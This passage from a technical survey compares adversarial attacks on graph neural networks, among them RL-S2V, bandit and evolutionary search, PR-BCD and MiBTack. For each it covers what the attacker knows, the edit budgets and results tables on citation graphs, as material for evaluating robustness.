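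RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An action adds or removes one edge. After the last edit, the reward is 1 if the model mislabels the target and −1 if it does not, so labels are enough. The program learns a function Q that estimates the final reward for each possible action. Scoring every pair of nodes in Cora would take 3.7 million values per edit, so RL-S2V picks one endpoint u first and the other endpoint v second:

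Q₁(s, u) = max over v of Q₂(s, u, v)

Here s is the current graph together with the target. Choosing an edge now takes two passes over the nodes, which compute 5,416 values in total on Cora. RL-S2V computes both functions with its own GNN and uses the same weights for all targets, so once trained, it can choose an edge for a node it has never queried.

### Deleting one edge

Dai and colleagues attacked a trained GCN on Citeseer, Cora, Pubmed (a citation network with 19,717 papers) and Finance. Finance holds one day of transactions from an e-commerce platform, with buyers, sellers and credit cards as nodes. The model separates normal transactions from abnormal ones. The attacker could delete a single edge within two hops of the target. The researchers also tried every permitted deletion to find the true worst case. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test nodes in each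 citation network and 812 in Finance.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| GradArgmax (white-box) | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| GeneticAlg (confidence) | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| RL-S2V (labels only) | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Every deletion tried | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

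The paper gives the success rate as about 10% on the small graphs and 4% on Finance. These figures are close to the worst-case falls in accuracy of 8 to 10 percentage points on the citation networks and 3.5 on Finance. Of the test nodes that the model labelled correctly before the attack, the worst deletion flipped 12.7% on Citeseer and Cora, 10.1% on Pubmed and 3.9% on Finance.

For the restricted level, RL-S2V attacked a second set of test nodes without querying the model about them. On Cora, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, while random deletion lowered it to 78.4% and the worst-case attack to 70.8%. Across the three citation networks, it did 55% to 68% of the worst-case damage, compared with 88% to 98% on the nodes it could query. On Finance, the two results were nearly the same, at 93% without queries and 94% with them.

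A cheap defence, dropping random edges during training, helped a little. It cut the damage from RL-S2V on Cora from 9.8 points to 8.9.

### How far the deletion-only rule limits the attacker

The general rule of Dai and colleagues is less strict than the one in this node experiment, which did not allow the attacker to add edges. The general rule limits the number of changed edges and requires every edge in the edited graph to join nodes that were at most b hops apart in the original. They argue that in a friendship network, it would look suspicious to befriend someone with whom one has no friends in common. With b = 2, the rule would let the attacker link friends of friends.

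An attacker who can only delete edges can cut the target off from some of its surroundings or change how much weight the rest receives, but cannot bring in features from elsewhere in the graph. Such an attacker also has very few options. The average node in Cora has four edges. If every node had exactly four, the target and its neighbours would have at most 16 edges in total, and an attacker who sees only labels could find the most damaging deletion by trying each one. That would take 16 queries, far fewer than the genetic algorithm's 1,000. Real neighbourhoods vary in size, but with so few options nearly any attacker who can query the model will do well, so the experiment is a weak test of how much confidence scores or gradients help.

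The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether an attacker can add edges. When attackers could add or delete one edge per target, six attacks made a GCN mislabel between 26% and 32% of the Cora targets at test time, compared with 12.7% for the most damaging single deletion. The comparison is inexact because Ngo and colleagues chose only a fifth of their targets at random.

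Dai and colleagues also report that accuracy falls to 60% or lower if the attacker can change two edges, but they don't say on which graphs. On Cora, accuracy would be at least ten points lower than after the worst single deletion. They kept to one deletion because the graphs are sparse and removing two edges might change a node's correct label. The average Citeseer node has only 2.8 edges, so two deletions would remove most of its citations.

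### Limiting which nodes the attacker can reach

In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Ma, Ding and Mei limit the attacker's access to nodes instead of the number of edges it changes. They argue that an attacker on a social network may control a few bot accounts but is unlikely to control a celebrity's. Their attacker can alter at most r nodes, none with a degree above m. In the experiments, r was 1% of the nodes, or 27 on Cora, and m excluded either the 10% or the 30% of nodes with the highest degree. The attacker sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions.

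This attack changes features and leaves the edges alone. It adds the same small vector to the features of every chosen node, and its aim is to lower accuracy across the whole graph, not to flip one target. Ma and colleagues concentrate on which nodes to choose. Let M be the matrix of a random walk that moves from a node to one of its neighbours, or stays put, with equal probability. They score node i by

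Iᵢ = Σⱼ [Mᴸ]ⱼᵢ

Iᵢ is the sum, over all starting nodes j, of the probability that an L-step random walk from j ends at i. For an L-layer GCN that averages over neighbours, the expected first-order rise in loss from altering node i is provably proportional to Iᵢ under some simplifying assumptions. The attacker can therefore use the graph alone to estimate which nodes have the most influence, but it needs the whole graph.

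Nodes with high scores often influence the same targets, so altering all of them wastes effort. A corrected version picks one node at a time, then ignores the targets that node already influences strongly and excludes its immediate neighbours from later picks. When the attacker could not alter the top 10% of nodes, this method lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy on Cora from 85.6% to 78.5%. Choosing nodes at random lowered it to 81.3%, and choosing the permitted nodes with the most edges lowered it to 78.2%, slightly better than the corrected score. The corrected score had a larger advantage over random choice against a seven-layer network that combines the outputs of all its layers, lowering accuracy from 86.2% to 52.7%, compared with 68.8% for random nodes.

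The experiments gave the attacker more help than the threat model suggests. Ma and colleagues chose the nodes without access to the model, but they used the victim model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which features to alter and in which direction. These gradients stood in for an attacker's domain knowledge, because the individual features in these datasets have no clear meaning.

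Nettack similarly restricts edge changes through its attacker nodes, but the accuracy figures here don't apply to edge attacks, because changing a node's features doesn't change which nodes it is connected to.

### A fixed number of queries

Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, returned to changing edges to attack a single target node. Their attacker knows the target's neighbours and true label and can query the model for class scores. The attack is direct because it changes only edges at the target. The attacker can change at most B edges, with a total cost of at most C, and make at most T queries. Each edge change has its own cost, since some connections may be harder to make or break than others.

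If a is the target's row of the adjacency matrix and s marks the entries to flip, the attacker solves

minimise over s: margin(a ⊕ s), with Σ sᵤ ≤ B and Σ cᵤsᵤ ≤ C

where ⊕ flips the marked entries and cᵤ is the cost of changing the edge to node u. Without gradients, the attacker has to learn from its queries which edges to flip. A bandit method suits this because it deals with repeated choices in which one sees only the result of the option chosen. The attack keeps a vector v with a number between 0 and 1 for each node and repeats four steps:

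1. Draw a random direction u and move v slightly that way, to v + δu.
2. Flip the B edges with the highest values and query the model.
3. Multiply the resulting margin L by the direction to get a rough gradient, g = (N/δ)Lu, where N is the number of nodes.
4. Move v against g and bring it back within the limits on edges and cost.

Each round uses one query. Zeroth-order optimisation, a standard way of estimating gradients from outputs, takes 2N queries per round, or 5,416 on Cora. Wang and colleagues allow only 50 queries in total by default.

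The other defaults are limits of five edges and a total cost of 25, with each edge costing between 1 and 5. Five edges cannot cost more than 25, so the cost limit has no effect at these settings. A tighter limit does have an effect. On Citeseer, raising the edge limit from four to six did not improve the attack when the cost limit stayed at 20.

Across three citation networks, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of the targets against a GCN and a simplified linear version of it, and on more than 90% in some settings. Wang and colleagues gave RL-S2V the same margin as its reward, and it reached at most 80%. It also needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar success, and its Q functions have to be trained before the attack. These success rates are much higher than those of a single deletion, but the average node in each of these networks has fewer than five edges. With five changes,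 as with Nettack's budget, the attacker can often make more changes than the target has real neighbours.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the total amount by which the attack's results fall short of the best fixed choice of edges. Over T queries it grows no faster than √N · T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per query shrinks towards zero as T grows. But the proof assumes a convex loss, which they acknowledge often doesn't hold. The bound is also loose for small T. With a constant of 1, it allows an average shortfall of about 20 (52 / 2.66) on Cora after 50 queries, while a margin computed from probabilities can only vary between −1 and 1. The bound on the average shortfall falls below 1 only after more than seven million queries. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence that the attack works than the bound is.

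An edge budget limits only the changes in the final graph, so it doesn't count the edits an attacker makes while testing. If a platform lets outsiders submit a graph and returns predictions, trial edits use up only queries. If it scores only its live network, the attacker has to make each trial edit for real. With a budget of five edges, 50 trials could then mean up to 250 visible changes.

### No queries and a view of one hop

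The attacker in *Blackknife*, published in June 2026, gets no answers from the victim model. It sees only the edges at its targets, along with the features of the targets, their neighbours and a limited set of nodes it may connect them to. But it knows the true label of every target, and it needs many targets to train a shared surrogate. The experiments used 10% of all nodes of the type under attack, such as papers in one dataset and movies in another.

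For each target, the attack gives every possible edge change a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to lower the surrogate's margin. It then picks the deletions with the highest weights and pairs each with an addition of the same type. Two further terms in the objective make the edits harder to notice. One penalises new neighbours that resemble the target less than the old ones did, and the other uses a classifier meant to distinguish edited neighbourhoods from clean ones. The pairing keeps the target's degree fixed, but the old neighbour's degree falls by one and the new neighbour's rises by one.

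With one pair per target, the attack flipped between 24% and 58% of the targets that five victim models had labelled correctly, depending on the model and dataset. With three pairs, it flipped between 54% and 84%. On the ACM dataset, a filter that removed new edges between dissimilar nodes hardly helped, lowering the attack's success rate against one model from 84% to 83%. An independent detector of edited neighbourhoods lowered it to 65%.

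One hop can be enough because a node's immediate surroundings reveal a lot about its label. A separate classifier that used only one-hop neighbourhoods reached 92% accuracy on ACM and 79% on DBLP, but only 56% on IMDB. Part of the attack's success also requires no model. On the same victim model, optimised rewiring beat random rewiring by 53, 28 and 24 points on the three datasets, which implies that random swaps alone flipped roughly 30% to 40% of the targets. Ngo and colleagues also found that a simple baseline could succeed on citation networks by choosing edges by degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate. A single edit made a GCN mislabel 11% to 15% of the targets.

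*Blackknife* had a higher average success rate than RL-S2V in all 45 combinations of dataset, victim model and budget, even though RL-S2V learns from queries and could change the same number of edges. This does not show that queries are of little use, because RL-S2V seems to have searched poorly. Against one model on ACM, its success rate rose from 16% to 50% and then fell to 13% as its budget grew, although an attacker can always leave part of a larger budget unused.

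The table compares what the four attackers know.

| Attack | Graph | Model | Labels | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V (Dai and colleagues) | Whole graph and features | Predicted labels, for all targets or only for other nodes | True labels of the nodes it trains on | One deletion within two hops |
| Ma and colleagues | Whole graph | No parameters or predictions, but averaged gradients simulate domain knowledge | None | Features of 1% of nodes, excluding those with the most edges |
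| Wang and colleagues | The target's neighbours | Class scores from 50 queries | The target's true label | Up to five edges at the target |
| *Blackknife* | One hop around each target, with features of permitted nodes | Nothing | True labels of all targets | Up to three deletion–addition pairs at the target |

No single ranking by knowledge fits these attackers. The attacker in *Blackknife* knows less about the model than the bandit attacker but needs far more labels. The attacker of Ma and colleagues needs no labels but has to see the whole graph.

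### What white-box results imply for weaker attackers

It may seem that a model which withstands a white-box attack must also withstand anyone who knows less. This is true only if the white-box attack finds the worst permitted edit. Let m* be the worst-case margin at the target. Every attacker who has to choose from the same edits ends up at m* or above:

m* ≤ m(white-box attack) and m* ≤ m(weaker attacker)

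These inequalities do not guarantee that the white-box result is below the weaker attacker's. A white-box method that relies on a shortcut, such as following gradients, may miss an edit that the weaker attacker finds by trial and error.

On the Finance dataset, RL-S2V used only labels but fooled the model on about seven more nodes than GradArgmax, which had full access. The gap was much larger when Dai and colleagues attacked a model that classifies whole graphs by their number of separate parts. On graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, GradArgmax lowered the accuracy of one such model from 98% to 75%, while RL-S2V lowered it to 49% and the genetic algorithm to 42%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model's final step, which pools all the nodes, makes the gradients of different edges similar.

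A stronger gradient attack can have the same problem. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) compared PRBCD, a leading gradient attack, with an evolutionary search that uses only the model's outputs. With up to ten edge changes on a version of Cora, PRBCD failed on 16 target nodes and the search failed on only two. PRBCD did better when limited to one edge change. The search also runs the model too many times for an attacker with only 50 queries.

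A white-box attacker can also run these query-based searches, since full access includes the model's outputs. A sound white-box evaluation should therefore try both gradient-based and query-based methods and count a node as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. The count is still only a lower bound on the number of vulnerable nodes.

A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful edit exists, but an attacker with less knowledge may not find it. Without queries, for example, RL-S2V did only about half of the possible damage on Cora.

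The worst case is easy to compute for one deletion but not for larger budgets. The bandit attacker on Cora can choose from about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ sets of five edges, too many to check one by one, so ruling out a successful attack requires a certificate that covers every edit the attacker can make. In the notation for separate budgets, c swaps of the *Blackknife* kind all lie within B(c, c), so a certificate for c additions and c removals would show that the swaps cannot succeed. If no such certificate exists, the swaps may still be harmless, because B(c, c) also contains additions without a matching removal.

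## White-box gradient attacks and evolutionary search

An attacker needs only one harmful set of edits, but a budget of several edges allows too many combinations to try them all. GradArgmax, a 2018 gradient attack, repeatedly flips the edge with the largest derivative, so an early mistake can waste part of the budget. Some later attacks adjust many possible flips together and choose a set only at the end, while others search by trial and error without gradients. None of these searches is exhaustive, so surviving one doesn't prove that a node is robust.

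### From whole edges to fractions

Let P hold one entry for each pair of nodes, with Pᵢⱼ = 1 if the attacker flips that pair. For a shared budget D, the test-time attack solves

maximise over P: L( f(A ⊕ P, X) ), with every Pᵢⱼ equal to 0 or 1 and Σ Pᵢⱼ ≤ D

where L is a loss that rises as the prediction gets worse. Gradients can't guide a choice between 0 and 1, so Xu and colleagues (2019) let each entry take any value in between. They called the attack projected gradient descent (PGD). Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, use the same relaxation:

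(A ⊕ P)ᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ if the edge is absent, and 1 − Pᵢⱼ if it is present

A value of 0.3 for a node pair creates a new edge of weight 0.3 if the pair is unconnected, or reduces the weight of an existing edge from 1 to 0.7. A GCN can process weighted edges, so the attacker can compute the loss and its derivatives with respect to these values. Each value is also the probability of flipping that pair, so the values sum to the expected number of flips.

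Every round takes a gradient step, P ← P + α ∂L/∂P, where α is the step size. A projection then brings the values back within the budget:

Π(P) = clip(P) if Σ clip(P) ≤ D, and clip(P − λ) otherwise, with λ such that Σ clip(P − λ) = D

Here clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Raising λ never increases the sum, so the attack can find λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains λ until it is small enough.

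Suppose there are five possible flips and a budget of two.

| Flip | Old value | Gradient step | New value | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | +0.40 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| b | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| c | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| d | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| e | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

After clipping, the new values add up to 2.5, which is over budget. Subtracting λ = 0.15 from each and clipping again brings the sum to exactly 2. Flip c's value fell from 0.40 to 0.35 despite its positive gradient, because the flips share one budget.

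The attack converts the fractional graph to a real one by including each flip at random with its own probability. The budget therefore holds only on average, and in this example about 24% of draws contain three or more flips. Xu and colleagues take 20 draws and reject those over budget. Geisler and colleagues replace the first draw with the D largest values, here a and b. The loss may be higher on the fractional graph than on any real graph drawn from it, so the attack's effect has to be measured on the real graph.

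### Why storing every pair fails

Most real graphs are sparse, so storing only the existing edges saves memory. An attacker who may add edges can't do this with PGD, because PGD also needs a derivative for every missing edge. Geisler and colleagues compare the memory needed to store all node pairs with the memory needed for existing edges alone.

| Graph | Nodes | All pairs | Existing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
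| Cora ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

These figures cover a single copy of the matrix, and an attack needs several times that much memory. An attack on PubMed takes around 20 GB, more than the 11 GB available on the graphics card used for most of the experiments. By extrapolation, an attack on Papers100M would need roughly one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

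### PR-BCD: keep the promising pairs, resample the rest

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) works on a random block of b pairs at a time:

1. Draw b pairs at random and set their values to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these values and project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with positive values and replace those at zero with new random pairs. If more than half the values are positive, drop the smallest so that half the block is new.
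4. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then stop resampling and refine the last block with smaller steps.
5. Return to the round with the highest loss and sample a real graph from its values.

Memory beyond what the model needs now grows with b instead of with the square of the number of nodes. The sampling did little to weaken an attack on the accuracy of a whole graph. With a budget of 10% of the edges in Cora ML, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD, which considers every pair of nodes, lowered it to 66.2%.

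On larger graphs, the attack never tests most node pairs. The arXiv graph has about 14.3 billion pairs, so a block of three million covers 0.02% of them. Even if the attack replaced the whole block in each of 500 rounds, it would test at most about a tenth of the pairs. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack need not test every edge, and their results support this. But when the attack fails, the harmful pair may not have been in any block.

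For a single target, PR-BCD draws pairs only from the target's own row of the adjacency matrix, which makes it a direct attack. A row of Papers100M has 111 million entries, few enough to store, but running a standard GNN on the whole graph is difficult. Geisler and colleagues therefore attack PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated message passing with one average weighted by personalised PageRank. Changing the target's edges alters one row of the matrix used to compute these weights, and a closed formula gives the new weights without recomputing PageRank for the whole graph. The attack fits in 11 GB of memory, and each round takes under ten seconds.

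### What the loss rewards

Against a single target, Geisler and colleagues minimise the margin, computed from raw scores. An attacker targeting the whole graph must also choose which nodes to use the budget on, so the choice of loss matters a great deal. Cross-entropy, −ln p(y), keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a node's wrong label. On PubMed, an attack with this loss used much of its budget on nodes that were already mislabelled, where further changes couldn't lower accuracy.

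The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, stops rewarding a node once the model mislabels it. That causes a different problem. The node's edges no longer receive a gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting λ from their values, so the node can drift back to the correct label. Geisler and colleagues propose

L = tanh( max over c ≠ y of s(c) − s(y) )

which favours nodes close to the boundary and still rewards pushing them a little beyond it. With PGD and 10% of the edges in Cora ML, this loss lowered the GCN's accuracy to 66.2%, compared with 72.0% for cross-entropy and 75.1% for Carlini–Wagner. The model, budget and search method were the same, so anyone who had tried only the Carlini–Wagner loss would have overestimated the model's robustness by nine points.

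### Single-node results

For their single-node tests, Geisler and colleagues used the same mix of 40 targets as Nettack but set the budget to a fraction of the target's degree. PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack on every model and budget they tried on Cora ML. The attackers' knowledge differed, because PR-BCD used the victim model's gradients while Nettack chose edges using its linear surrogate.

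They also compared PR-BCD with SGA, an attack that uses a similar surrogate and limits its edits to a subgraph around the target. The table gives the percentage of targets that each attack flipped on a GCN at test time.

| Graph | Attack | ¼ of degree | ½ of degree | Full degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | PR-BCD | 38 | 65 | 96 |
| Cora ML | SGA | 36 | 51 | 82 |
| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 42 | 66 | 85 |
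| Citeseer | SGA | 34 | 50 | 72 |
| arXiv | PR-BCD | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| arXiv | SGA | 58 | 90 | 98 |

On Cora ML, with a budget of half the target's degree, about one target in seven would have seemed robust under SGA but not under PR-BCD. PR-BCD's advantage doesn't come only from knowing the victim model. When the victim was the same kind of linear model as SGA's surrogate, PR-BCD still flipped 57% of the targets at this budget, compared with 43% for SGA. SGA sometimes did better when the victim was retrained on the edited graph. With a budget equal to the target's degree, it flipped 97% of the linear model's Citeseer targets, compared with 92% for PR-BCD.

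PR-BCD also flipped the predictions for around 90% of its targets on Papers100M when it attacked an undefended PPRGo with a budget of a quarter of each target's degree. Geisler and colleagues conclude that GNNs on large graphs are extremely fragile. But the budget grows with degree, as it does for Nettack, so the percentages don't compare the graphs at an equal number of edits.

### LR-BCD adds a limit at each node

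A global budget lets an attacker concentrate all its edits on a few nodes. Gosch and colleagues (2023) therefore extended PR-BCD to LR-BCD, which adds a local limit: no node's degree may grow by more than a set fraction. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compare their own attack with LR-BCD and set the fraction to one half, so a node with four edges can gain at most two. Read strictly, the limit also bars new edges to nodes with only one edge, although such low-degree neighbours carry the most weight in a GCN.

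LR-BCD sorts the possible flips by value and goes down the list. It accepts a flip only if both ends stay within their limits, and it stops when the global budget runs out. In the five-flip example, suppose a and b both add an edge to a node that can gain only one. LR-BCD accepts a, skips b and accepts c. The rule limits only how much a node's degree can grow, so it is looser than a local budget that counts every change at a node, including removals.

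### Where a gradient misjudges a flip

The Nettack experiments already showed that a gradient can misjudge a whole edge flip. The earlier averaging example shows how the error arises. The target and its two neighbours have scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and an outsider has −1. With an edge of weight p to the outsider, the mean is

m(p) = (1.2 − p) / (3 + p)

At p = 0 the slope is −4.2/9, or −0.47. Extending this slope to a whole edge gives an estimated mean of 0.40 − 0.47 = −0.07, which would make the label wrong. The true mean with the edge added is 0.05, so the label stays correct.

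PGD and PR-BCD recompute the gradient after every step, so they can correct an error of this kind. They are less able to correct an error in which the slope has the wrong sign. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + 0.3p − 2 ReLU(p − 0.5), because a unit in the network activates when p passes 0.5. At p = 0 the margin rises with p, so an attacker following the gradient leaves the edge alone, even though adding the whole edge would lower the margin from 0.5 to −0.2.

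The effect of one flip can also depend on which other flips the attacker has made. In the averaging example, cutting the neighbour with score 0.4 has a slope of zero, because its score equals the mean. Once the attacker has cut the 0.6 neighbour, the same cut lowers the mean from 0.3 to 0.2. In a two-layer GCN on Cora ML, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that each node had several flips whose gradient had the wrong sign, and several pairs of flips whose joint effect was the opposite of their separate effects.

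### EvA: evolution instead of gradients

Their alternative, EvA, searches over real graphs and uses only the model's outputs. Each candidate is a list of at most D pairs to flip. With the default settings, EvA works as follows:

1. Create 1,024 random candidates in which every pair includes a target node.
2. Run the model on each edited graph and score the result.
3. Choose parents by repeatedly drawing two candidates and keeping the better one.
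4. Cut two parents' lists at 30 random points and join alternating pieces into a new list.
5. Replace each pair with probability 1%, favouring new pairs at targets that the model still labels correctly.
6. Keep the best candidates and repeat from step 2, for 500 rounds in total.

A list of flips takes far less memory to store than a value for every pair of nodes. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora ML in the inductive setting, where accuracy was 81.1% before the attack. The budget is a share of the edges that touch the test nodes.

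| Attack | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvA | 74.8 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 35.4 |
| PR-BCD | 76.4 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
| EvA with local limits | 75.1 | 60.2 | 56.1 | 52.9 |
| LR-BCD | 78.5 | 71.1 | 64.4 | 57.4 |

EvA did more damage with 10% of the edges than PR-BCD did with 20%. At budgets of 5% and 10%, EvA beat PR-BCD even when only EvA had to respect local limits. PR-BCD could have chosen any graph available to EvA, so it missed graphs within its budget that were more harmful than the ones it found. Larger blocks or more rounds barely improved PR-BCD's results. A gradient attack may therefore stop improving long before it reaches the worst case.

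EvA also misses harmful graphs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues write that it consistently beats LR-BCD under local limits, but their PubMed results contradict this. With a budget of 15% of the edges, EvA lowered the GCN's accuracy to 61.0%, while LR-BCD lowered it to 56.8%. On arXiv with a 1% budget, EvA did slightly worse than PR-BCD, leaving accuracy at 66.9% compared with 66.3% for PR-BCD. Splitting the target nodes into groups and attacking one group at a time allowed EvA to lower accuracy to 61.1%. Grouping also improved PR-BCD, but not enough to match EvA with grouping.

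The difference between attacks also depends on whether the test is transductive or inductive. In a transductive test on Cora ML with a budget of 15% of the edges, three attacks, including EvA and PR-BCD, left the GCN's accuracy between 58.7% and 60.8%. In the inductive test with the same budget, accuracy under EvA and PR-BCD differed by 15 points.

These accuracy figures describe attacks on many nodes at once, and much of EvA's advantage there comes from scoring candidates by accuracy. With a budget of 5% of the edges on Cora ML, a version modelled on the 2018 genetic algorithm lowered accuracy only to 78.9%. Switching its score from cross-entropy to accuracy lowered this to 54.0%, while improving only the mutations lowered it to 72.5%. For a single target, accuracy is the same for every failed candidate and can't rank them, so EvA uses the same tanh loss as PR-BCD.

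With up to ten edits, EvA left far fewer single-node targets unflipped than PR-BCD. PR-BCD did better with one edit, but that advantage matters little for a direct attack, because the attacker can try an edit between the target and each of the 2,809 other nodes.

In the experiments, EvA scored 1,024 candidates in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 512,000 model evaluations, while PR-BCD used about 600 forward and backward passes. To save time, EvA can combine all the candidates into one large graph and evaluate them in a single pass. On PubMed, the two attacks performed about equally well when each had less than a minute, and EvA kept improving after that. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many evaluations may be unrealistic in some scenarios.

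### MiBTack: the fewest edits for each node

With a fixed budget, an attack may use more edits than it needs on one node and fail narrowly on another. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest set of edits that flips each node. Writing a for the target's row of the adjacency matrix and s for the flips, their attack, MiBTack, solves

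minimise over s: Σ sᵤ, with margin(a ⊕ s) < 0 and every sᵤ equal to 0 or 1

The attacker knows the model's weights and changes only edges at the target. Projecting directly onto this constraint is hard, because the set of graphs with a negative margin has no simple shape. MiBTack therefore alternates between two easier steps. It first runs a gradient step and a projection under a temporary budget D. Then it rounds the result to a real graph and checks the label. If the label has flipped, the budget shrinks, and otherwise it grows:

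after a success, D ← min( D − 1, D(1 − β) )

after a failure, D ← max( D + 1, D(1 + β) )

With β = 0.1, a success at a budget of 40 lowers the budget to 36, and a success at 5 lowers it to 4. The attack crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, taking smaller steps as it settles.

MiBTack also uses a different projection from PGD. It subtracts the (D + 1)-th largest value from every entry and sets any negative results to zero. In the five-flip example with a budget of two, it would subtract 0.50, leaving a and b at 0.60 and 0.30 and the other flips at zero, whereas PGD left four flips with positive values. At most D flips remain positive, so rounding them all up to 1 stays within the budget.

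MiBTack first tries one step towards each wrong class and then starts with the most promising one, because the class with the second-highest score isn't always the easiest to reach.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 random test nodes in each of four graphs. MiBTack changed the predicted class of every node attacked. The table compares the total number of edits it made on a GCN with the total for a greedy version that adds one edge at a time.

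| Graph | Greedy | MiBTack | MiBTack's average per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 1.3 |
| Citeseer | 484 | 444 | 1.8 |
| PubMed | 357 | 348 | 1.4 |
| PolBlogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 7.8 |

If the GCN already mislabelled some of the random nodes, the averages for the others are higher. Even so, Nettack's budget (29 for an average PolBlogs node) is usually far more than an attacker needs. But a large budget doesn't guarantee success. PR-BCD, with the target's degree as its budget, used about 7,100 edits on PolBlogs and still failed on some targets.

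Zhang and colleagues measure each node's robustness by the number of edits needed. This number rises with degree, but many nodes in Cora and Citeseer need fewer edits than half their number of neighbours. The GCN also tends to label nodes that need more edits correctly and with high confidence.

MiBTack's edit count is only an upper bound on the minimum number of edits needed to flip a node. If MiBTack flips a node with three edits, two or even one might have been enough. On PubMed, Nettack flipped all 250 targets of a linear GCN with 359 edits in total, while MiBTack used 364, so MiBTack missed a smaller set of edits for at least one node.

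A minimal edit barely moves the target node across the decision boundary, so retraining could easily reverse the misclassification. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a margin below −γ for attacks made before training. As they raised γ from 0 to 0.2, the accuracy of retrained models on the targets fell towards zero, but the attacks needed more edits.

### Graph transformers need a continuous stand-in

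All these gradient attacks require a model that accepts fractional edges, and graph transformers often don't. In many of these models, every node can draw on every other node through attention, a weighted average with learned weights. The model receives information about edges through positional encodings, which describe where a node sits in the graph, or through changes to the attention weights. Graphormer, for example, looks up a learned vector for each whole-number degree and a learned attention bias for each whole-number distance, so it has no vector for a degree of 3.4.

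*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) replaces such parts with continuous versions. The relaxed model's output must match the original's on every real graph and change continuously between graphs, with a gradient almost everywhere. The model must also run without much more time or memory.

For Graphormer's degrees, they interpolate between the two nearest vectors:

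z(d) = (1 − η) z(k) + η z(k + 1), where k is d rounded down and η = d − k

A degree of 3.4 gives 60% of the vector for 3 and 40% of the vector for 4. For distances, an edge of weight w gets length 1/w. The model then finds the shortest path and interpolates between the attention biases for the two nearest whole-number distances. A new edge of weight 0.1 has length 10, so it doesn't shorten an existing route of three hops. It shortens that route only when its weight exceeds one third. Below that weight, the distance term gives the attack no gradient, but the degrees still do.

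A gradient attack on a graph transformer may fail without a suitable relaxation because it receives no useful gradient, and this failure is easy to mistake for robustness. Foth and colleagues built relaxations for five graph transformers, ran up to nine attacks and reported the strongest at each budget. Some of the transformers were even more fragile than message-passing GNNs. The study's node-classification attacks lowered accuracy across the whole graph, so the results don't show how many edits it takes to change the prediction for one chosen node. EvA needs only a model's outputs, so it could attack a graph transformer without a relaxation.

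## Adding edges compared with removing them

An added edge and a removed edge each count as one change under a shared budget, but an attacker has far more possible edges to add than existing edges to remove. In tests on single nodes in citation networks, additions did much more damage than removals. In some tests that changed edges across a whole graph, removals were just as harmful or worse.

### The number of choices

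Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, so if a target has four neighbours, an attacker can remove any of its four edges or add any of 2,805 new ones. With two changes at the target, the attacker can choose from 6 pairs of removals, 11,220 combinations of one removal and one addition, and 3,932,610 pairs of additions.

An attacker who can only remove edges at this target has 15 possible edits, however large the budget. Running the model on all 15 tests whether the target is robust. There are more possible additions than removals, which helps the attacker, who needs only the most harmful edge.

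### What each kind of edit can do

Adding an edge can bring in the features of any node in the graph, while removing edges can at most leave the target with only its own features. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, argue that removals are therefore a lesser concern. If a target loses all its edges, a GCN at worst classifies it like an ordinary neural network that processes each node separately, and such networks still classify fairly well.

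This argument has two weak points. At test time the GCN still uses weights it learned on averaged features, so it may classify an isolated node less accurately than a network trained without edges. In a graph without node features, such as PolBlogs, the model has almost no information about an isolated node.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, explain why adding edges is effective using the breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics. Suppose a node combines n inputs, its own and its neighbours', and the attacker adds m more. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction m / (n + m) that can push the result arbitrarily far. For a mean, one extreme input is enough, so the breakdown point is 1 / (n + 1). For a median, the attacker must add n inputs, so it is 1/2. A target with four neighbours has five inputs, so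 one added edge can break the mean, but breaking the median takes five.

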